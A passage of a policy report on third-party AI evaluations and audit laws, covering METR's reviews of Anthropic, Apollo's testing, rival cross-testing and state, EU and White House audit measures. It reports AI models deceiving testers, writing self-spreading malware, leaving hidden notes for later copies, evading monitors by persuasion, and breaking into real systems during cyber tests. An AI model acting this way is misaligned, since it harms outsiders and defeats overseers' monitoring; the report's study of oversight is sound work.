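Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that CAISI extended this work to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI through agreements signed in May 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The agreements let government staff test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements support only voluntary improvements, so a company can decline to fix what the testers find.

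### Apollo Research and an early Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo placed the model in scenarios that encouraged it to pursue a goal at any cost, and tested whether it would deceive people to succeed. It did so often enough that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even internally. In some runs the model tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

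Anthropic blamed much of the behaviour on the early version's tendency to follow harmful instructions, which its own testers had also noticed. It traced this tendency partly to training examples it had left out by mistake. Anthropic then trained the model further and judged from its own tests that the released version behaved much better.

Anthropic published a summary of Apollo's findings in its system card, but not the financial terms of the assessment. Apollo's warning applied only to the early version of the model, so the evidence that the fix worked came from Anthropic. A second test by Apollo, on the released version, would have been a stronger check.

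### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work for Anthropic has mostly consisted of checking the company's reasoning. It began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models could, on their own initiative, do something that contributes to a later catastrophe. They rated this risk as very low but not fully negligible.

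METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read unredacted drafts, raw examples from Anthropic's tests and a critique by an internal Anthropic team. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions behind the report's argument, including the assumption that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistency.

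The checklist led to the most useful correction. Bowman and colleagues relied partly on the model's chain of thought, which seemed to show that it could not hide a complicated plan. That evidence is weaker if training has penalised the model for writing down suspicious thoughts, because the model may have learned to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. It had not looked closely enough, though it had not necessarily meant to mislead anyone. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

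An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic dealt with many of these, so the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, including some new ones. METR still thought a model could act on bad motives by habit, without spelling them out in its chain of thought. It agreed that the risk was low, largely because the models' abilities were limited.

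METR could not publish the answers to the checklist and had no way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer models. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

METR (2026) next reviewed two drafts of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and was much more critical. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Later evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to accept that the risk was very low.

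In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR's review of that rating appeared on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A fuller account of the findings comes from the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*:

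- METR agreed that the risk was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to the safeguards and to alignment training.
- It doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.
- Anthropic had tested how well its models could hide their actions, but the test left out some ways of evading the company's monitoring. For example, a model might persuade the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later did this in real incidents.
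- The internal version contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. They led METR to consider the monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested, and it recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

A rating that depends on a model's limited abilities may not hold for the model's successor. METR's explanation is therefore more useful than the rating, because it identifies what Anthropic would have to improve before its models become more capable. METR recommended that Anthropic let people attack the whole monitoring system as a determined opponent would.

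On November 5, METR published two further documents, based on much deeper access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress on clearly specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, contrary to the company's conclusion.

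Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, so it was not conceding METR's point about July.

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. A second opinion would have been most valuable on this evidence, but readers had to rely on METR's judgement.

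METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in October 2025 and again in May, October and November 2026. This could mean that the ratings were right or that METR was too lenient. METR also corrected facts, criticised the company's methods and disagreed about the threshold, which is some evidence against leniency. But it is not yet known how Anthropic would respond if METR said publicly that the company's models were too dangerous to use.

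### When two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company had its own staff test the models through an API with some safeguards relaxed, and published its results in August. Neither gave the other access to its weights or training data.

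Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. It also found that every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or endorsed their mistaken beliefs. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they made few false statements. OpenAI's models answered more questions and made more mistakes. OpenAI responded to the criticisms partly by pointing to improvements in GPT-5, which it had released that month and which was not part of the exchange.

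Few outsiders could have matched the testers' experience or their collections of tests. But a company may have trained its own models to do well on the kinds of test it uses, which would make a rival's models look worse. Each company gains customers if the other looks unsafe, but each also has reason to be lenient if it expects the other to publish its own findings next. Both benefit if the public concludes that AI companies can police one another.

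Each company's access also depended on its rival's goodwill. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude that August, alleging that OpenAI had breached its terms, though it said it would still allow safety testing. The exchange gave each company another expert's view of its models, but customers could not rely on it as an independent check.

### Tests that harmed or endangered outsiders

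Assessors can also create risks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

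The institute published an account of the incident on August 4 and no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. Newer Claude models behaved better when researchers repeated the scenario, but XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested. If only one of the two had investigated, the public might have seen its preferred explanation presented as settled.

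An evaluation company built cybersecurity tests for Anthropic in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents.

Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but the search missed some relevant files. The company discovered the gap while collecting transcripts for METR's outside review, before METR had read any of them. The missed files contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

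Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents in part to poor operational security and to the company's models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A sealed test might not have revealed that willingness, but the people whose systems were attacked had never agreed to take part.

Hospitals and universities have committees that review human-subject research before the experiments begin. Tests of dangerous AI abilities need a comparable check when a mistake could affect outsiders. Someone other than the team running the test could confirm that the model cannot reach the internet, watch the runs and have the power to stop them. The developer shares responsibility because it supplies a model without its normal safeguards.

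### Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. If companies promise to slow down, outsiders need a way to check that they do. Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks.

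Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators would have the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but Amodei said the company could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive". Chiodo worries that a mass of documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, so auditors mainly need access to people. They also need expertise to match each role in the development team, or some of the work will go unexamined.

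Chiodo also expects embedded auditors to make friends with the people they assess, which would make criticism harder. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The experiments by Moore and colleagues on unconscious bias support this concern. Anthropic could limit the problem by rotating evaluators, as US law requires for the lead partners on financial audits.

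METR's ties to AI companies make the concern more pressing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR refuses cash from the companies for its assessments, but states on its website that they have provided access and tokens, which it uses for research. Gyges argues that free use of expensive models is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme supported by a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof the money was meant for METR.

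The critics disagree with Amodei most sharply over redactions. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards predicts that decisions about redactions will be political and commercial, not technical. Amodei's promise protects the evaluators' conclusion, but a company can keep that promise and still remove the evidence that would persuade a sceptic. METR's November assessment came close to this, keeping its conclusions but losing most of the best evidence.

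In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and see which evaluators do careful work. Cotra considers METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face a good example, although METR published its methods but not its exact prompts or code.

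The comparison with banking also has a weakness, because bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), by the law professor Evelyn Aswad, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Gyges argues that it cannot, because METR knows that Anthropic could end the arrangement. That threat is real, but ending the arrangement would also embarrass a company that has promoted the idea so publicly. Evaluators who can publish have some influence as long as customers, investors or governments pay attention to them.

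### How Anthropic has carried out the plan

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving METR this kind of access. It had also recently signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to 春夏冬, six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal systems. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's risk assessment team, so it comes closer than earlier reviews did to what the higher AI Assurance Levels require.

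The team cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the models' architecture. Anthropic believes that leaking the architecture would be especially damaging and that it usually has little relevance to risk, but will share it when it matters. The company encourages employees to discuss everything else with the METR team as they would with colleagues, which partly meets Chiodo's demand for access to people. The contract also separates the six from METR's other staff to keep confidential information from spreading.

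Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic decides a narrow task requires | Findings that Anthropic has approved |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Findings without approval, except for redactions in agreed categories |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team can see | The same as in tier 2 |

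In the upper two tiers, Anthropic makes the final decision on what belongs in a redacted category. Evaluators can say publicly whether they consider the redactions justified, and METR can also report how much access it received. These rights matter because outsiders have few other ways to tell whether the company has applied a category too broadly.

The November assessment appeared three weeks after this announcement. METR states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it, which is much broader than a few agreed categories. Readers of future reports should therefore check which terms applied before they assume the October promises did.

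Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio spent two months on a pilot review of what Anthropic's February 2026 report said about chemical and biological weapons. 春夏冬 reports that it received the unredacted text and 110 pages of additional material, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 questions. Anthropic kept the right to veto or redact the review. SecureBio agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 enabling a catastrophe with known weapons was very low but not negligible, and that the risk with new weapons was low but considerably uncertain.

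SecureBio published its review in July. In August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in one of its safety filters for eleven months, and it retroactively worsened its rating for known weapons. A review of documents is unlikely to find a fault that the company has not recorded. Regular tests of the live filter would have been more likely to find the gap.

Anthropic wants a pooled fund or a government to pay evaluators eventually, but neither kind of funding is available yet. It is therefore paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate models and test safeguards, while METR and other non-profits may use their own funds for some pilot work. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's definition of independence requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture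 is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it may still want to keep a valuable client happy.

The plan has moved quickly from an essay to a working team of six. But Anthropic employs thousands of people, so METR's team can examine only a small part of their work. It will have to choose carefully what to examine, preferably without telling the company in advance.

### Unpublished assessments and missing comparisons

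Developers chose to take part in nearly all of these assessments, and there is no report on a company that turns assessors away. Developers that volunteer may be more careful than average, as with the British companies that kept their audits after the law stopped requiring them, so their good results don't show that other developers would do as well.

Publication is also selective. The public knows the details of only a few of CAISI's evaluations. Institutes and companies like to describe flaws they have already fixed. They have less reason to describe a test that found nothing because it was too short, or a warning the developer ignored.

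Even a complete collection of case reports would not show what would have happened without outside assessors. OpenAI's own engineers might have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent a week later, or criminals might have found them first. Anthropic might never have re-examined its training records if METR had not asked.

Developers could at least make the outsiders' contribution measurable by giving a neutral party a sealed list of the flaws they already know about before an assessment begins. Suppose a company lists 20 flaws, and the outsiders then find 10, of which 5 are on the list and 5 are new. The company had already found half of the outsiders' flaws, so if it had also found about half of all the flaws, there are about 40 in total. The two teams have found 25 between them, which leaves about 15 undiscovered. The true number would be higher if both teams tend to overlook the same kinds of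 flaw.

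## Laws and pledges that call for outside AI audits

So far, frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to let outsiders assess their models. Illinois will soon require outside assessments, California is writing rules for auditors, the European Union has a code that calls for outside evaluators, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. These measures are too new to have produced results. New York City's older law on hiring software is the AI audit mandate with a measured record.

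### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

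The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although discrimination law would still apply.

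Most of these tools are not generative AI, so the law's record provides little information about chatbots, but it is useful as evidence on how to design a mandate.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The law applies only if a tool's output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may believe that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

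Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may well be fair, but an employer that gets a bad result can also publish nothing and either stop using the tool or decide that the law never covered it.

The city did little to find out which employers were breaking the law. The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible department relied on complaints and had received only two. Candidates rarely know that software rejected them, so few have reason to complain. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about the tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

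In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, cites the law as a cautionary example, saying the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. California and New York already required large AI developers to publish safety information, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor. The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit rule to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

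Under these thresholds, a company has much less room than a New York employer to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. From January 2027, the companies must also file a yearly statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of the companies that file. Anyone can then check whether each listed company has published its audit.

The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, which requires a company to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. However, the company sets its own risk thresholds, so a company with a weak framework could pass the audit.

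The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This might lead to a deeper check, because an auditor who takes the clause seriously would have to ask whether the company's published test results are accurate, and might need to repeat some of the tests.

It is less certain whether the auditor could do so. The law grants access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. It does not mention access to the models, so a company could argue that an auditor needs only documents. The company may also make the auditor read sensitive papers on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

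The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which may not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, though US law has restricted this for financial auditors since the Enron scandal. It also creates no body to inspect the auditors' work, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has settled what those are for frontier AI.

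The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the rules, the methods used, the information reviewed and the auditor's conflicts of interest. It must also include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, much like a financial auditor's separate opinion on controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may remove trade secrets and material that affects security or public safety, as long as it explains the redactions. The law entitles the Attorney General only to the redacted report, so officials may see no more of the evidence than the public does.

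A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company large enough to fall under the rule. It could also be less than the price of a thorough audit, which Brundage and colleagues put at $1 million or more for AAL-2. The main incentive to comply will probably have to be the threat to a company's reputation. An unfavourable audit carries no penalty in itself, but a company can be penalised for failing to follow its own framework, and the auditor's report could become evidence against it.

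### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

Two laws that California's governor signed on September 9, 2026 set up a system for approving and registering AI auditors, but no company has to hire one.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and procedures for suspending them, by January 1, 2028, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, provided they don't depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes relevant to its independence.

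AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove offenders and refer them to the Attorney General. Auditors may not look for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have stopped them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the final law does not mention this restriction. Accountants in good standing can be exempt from some of the requirements, in which case the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

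SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the registry uses the same definition, an evaluator who only tests whether a model can help build a weapon might not have to register.

Illinois will start requiring audits on the day California's criteria are due, a year before California has to have its registry. The first auditors under the Illinois law will therefore probably work without approval from any state.

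Virginia is further behind. HB 797 became law on April 8, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, describes it in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as an instruction to recommend legislation for licensing IVOs. But the text of the act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), asks a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, and to consider licensing only if it recommends such a framework. The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026.

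### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused in July 2025.

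Signatories to the code agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models in addition to running their own tests. They must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. The code covers risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These evaluations test the model itself, while the Illinois audit mainly examines the company's paperwork.

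A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while specialists are scarce, but a developer could make it easier to qualify for by offering evaluators unattractive terms.

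It is also still unclear who qualifies as an outside evaluator. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on this and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to fund competitions and grants that would help more evaluators enter the market.

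The developer sends its full safety report, with any available reports from the evaluators, to the AI Office. It publishes a summary only where doing so would help to assess or reduce the risks. The European regulator should therefore see more of the evidence than its counterpart in Illinois, though European users may see less than users in Illinois do. The AI Act also allows much larger penalties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

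The table compares the measures, along with the White House accord. It leaves out Virginia, which has not yet set any rules.

| | New York City | Illinois | California | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be audited | Employers with covered hiring tools | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Six companies, by their own promise |
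| Against what | No pass mark; selection rates by sex and ethnicity | The law's rules on safety frameworks | Standards still to come | Systemic risks | The company's internal controls |
| Who picks and pays | Employer or tool vendor | Developer | Client | Developer | Developer |
| Access | Not specified | "Reasonably necessary" materials | Not specified | Adequate access, information and time | Not specified |
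| Publication | Summary of results | Summary and redacted report | IVOs' yearly reports on their methods, to the state | Summary, if it helps reduce risk | Not specified |
| Penalties | Up to $1,500 per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Auditors can lose registration | Fines under the AI Act | None |
| Start | July 2023 | January 2028 | Criteria by January 2028, registry by January 2029 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |

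### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
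2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

This is close to the structure of a listed company's legally required financial oversight, but the accord creates no new legal duties and refers only vaguely to future laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was just "a start".

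The accord set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that on December 3 the White House announced deadlines the companies had accepted after meeting its AI task force. Each company agreed that by December 31, 2026, it would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

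So the auditors will be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check against. That could be useful if the companies let them comment on the drafts, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging it later. A company could keep its pledge by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, because the pledges set no date for finishing an audit and don't say whether anyone will publish the results.

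Desai, whose company sells AI assurance, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Anthropic, which already works with METR and Accenture, may not need to hire anyone new.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to define independence in its AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious loopholes. Its check on employment doesn't cover recent jobs at the company being evaluated, past consulting or pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also lets an evaluator's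 donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it can't stop an evaluator from worrying about losing future access.

Closing all these gaps might leave very few eligible evaluators, because so many specialists have worked for a developer or hope to. Job offers are an exception, because a ban on negotiating one during an audit, like California's, places little burden on honest auditors. The companies could add such a ban to their contracts before the end of December.

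### Federal proposals

The Illinois audit rule has no federal equivalent yet. Federal proposals differ mainly on whether the government should do the testing itself or supervise others who do it.

An executive order that Trump signed in 2026 provides for government review of powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that a draft allowed 90 days for the review, and that the final order cut this to 30 after the industry objected. Brundage and colleagues expect even an AAL-1 audit to take a few weeks to a few months, so 30 days allows limited assurance at best.

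The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would legally require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing their most advanced models. The VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines to help companies and outside evaluators agree on what good evaluation looks like.

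The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit evaluators and arrange their funding. It argues that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. This is overstated, because British and American government institutes have tested models at public expense, but it is true of most of the evidence customers see.

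A developer could comply with the Illinois law by following a federal law instead, if the federal law required independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. The accord would not qualify because it has no binding requirements.

### The dispute over mandates

Supporters of audit mandates argue that disclosure alone is too weak. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish safety frameworks but does not require an outside check. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposes using the law as the national model and argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without third-party verification, the state might be able to enforce it only in fairly egregious cases. This is plausible, since a regulator who sees only what a company publishes has little chance of detecting false statements.

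They also want a common baseline. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for making it a profession. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic group, backed both Californian bills as complementary parts of one system. Approval by a public body would give a hospital or bank at least some way to tell a competent auditor from a firm that only calls itself one.

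The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accountancy firms, which risk their reputation on each opinion. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite that risk. Better evidence supports inspection by a regulator, which neither Illinois nor the accord provides for.

Many of the critics also want outside assessment but object to the form that mandates give it. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's AI safety law, compares a compliance audit to a detective who checks only that a suspect's alibi is consistent. It argues that assessors should also repeat the developer's tests of what a model can do and attack its safeguards. The Illinois law allows these tests but doesn't require them. Auditors there must publish their methods, so readers will at least be able to see which auditors ran tests and which only read documents.

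CDT fears that a badly designed auditing system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The second concern applies to Illinois, whose law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Biased hiring decisions, bad medical advice and most fraud fall outside that definition. Most customers would therefore learn little from a clean audit about the problems they are likely to meet, though some will surely take it as general approval, as website visitors did with TRUSTe's privacy seal.

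Laws could also make a poor test compulsory. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. Writing today's methods into law could keep them in use after researchers have found better ones.

Waiting for better methods has its own risks, however. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". They argue that acting too early can entrench policies that don't work, while delay leaves people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to address this dilemma because it lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose evidence, and lets government bodies verify their claims, so that later laws can build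 on what officials learn. They say California will also have to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have an interest in rules that leave the design of safety practices to companies.

People can learn from early laws only if someone collects the results. Starting in 2029, the Illinois agency must report every year on safety incidents and recommend changes to the law, but it is not required to study whether the audits find anything.

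The objection that audits cost small firms too much is weaker against current laws than against future ones. Illinois exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less, and California doesn't require any developer to buy an audit. Desai warns that expensive assurance could still shut out smaller developers, which might happen if large customers start to insist on it.

Small auditors may feel the cost sooner. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the registry. If registration fees had to cover $5 million and 50 auditors signed up, each would owe $100,000 a year. The final law may cost less, and general state funds could pay for part of it, but a fee close to that would favour large accountancy firms over the small non-profits that have done much of the testing so far.

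The more immediate problem is that auditors are already scarce, and six of the world's richest companies have promised to hire them within the same four weeks. Firms with little experience of AI will be tempted to fill the gap. A mandate that starts in 2028 gives people time to train, and the prospect of steady work encourages them to do so. A CDT expert told CIO Dive that California's laws are a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

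Audits could also help protect companies in court. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The final law offers much weaker protection, making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from an AI system. However, this wording refers to whether an audit took place, not to what it found. Suppose a patient sues over dangerous advice from a chatbot whose developer has passed a cybersecurity audit. The developer could tell the jury about the audit, and the patient's lawyers would have to explain that the auditor never looked at medical advice. California's agency could limit this problem by recognising only standards that require auditors to state prominently what they did not examine.
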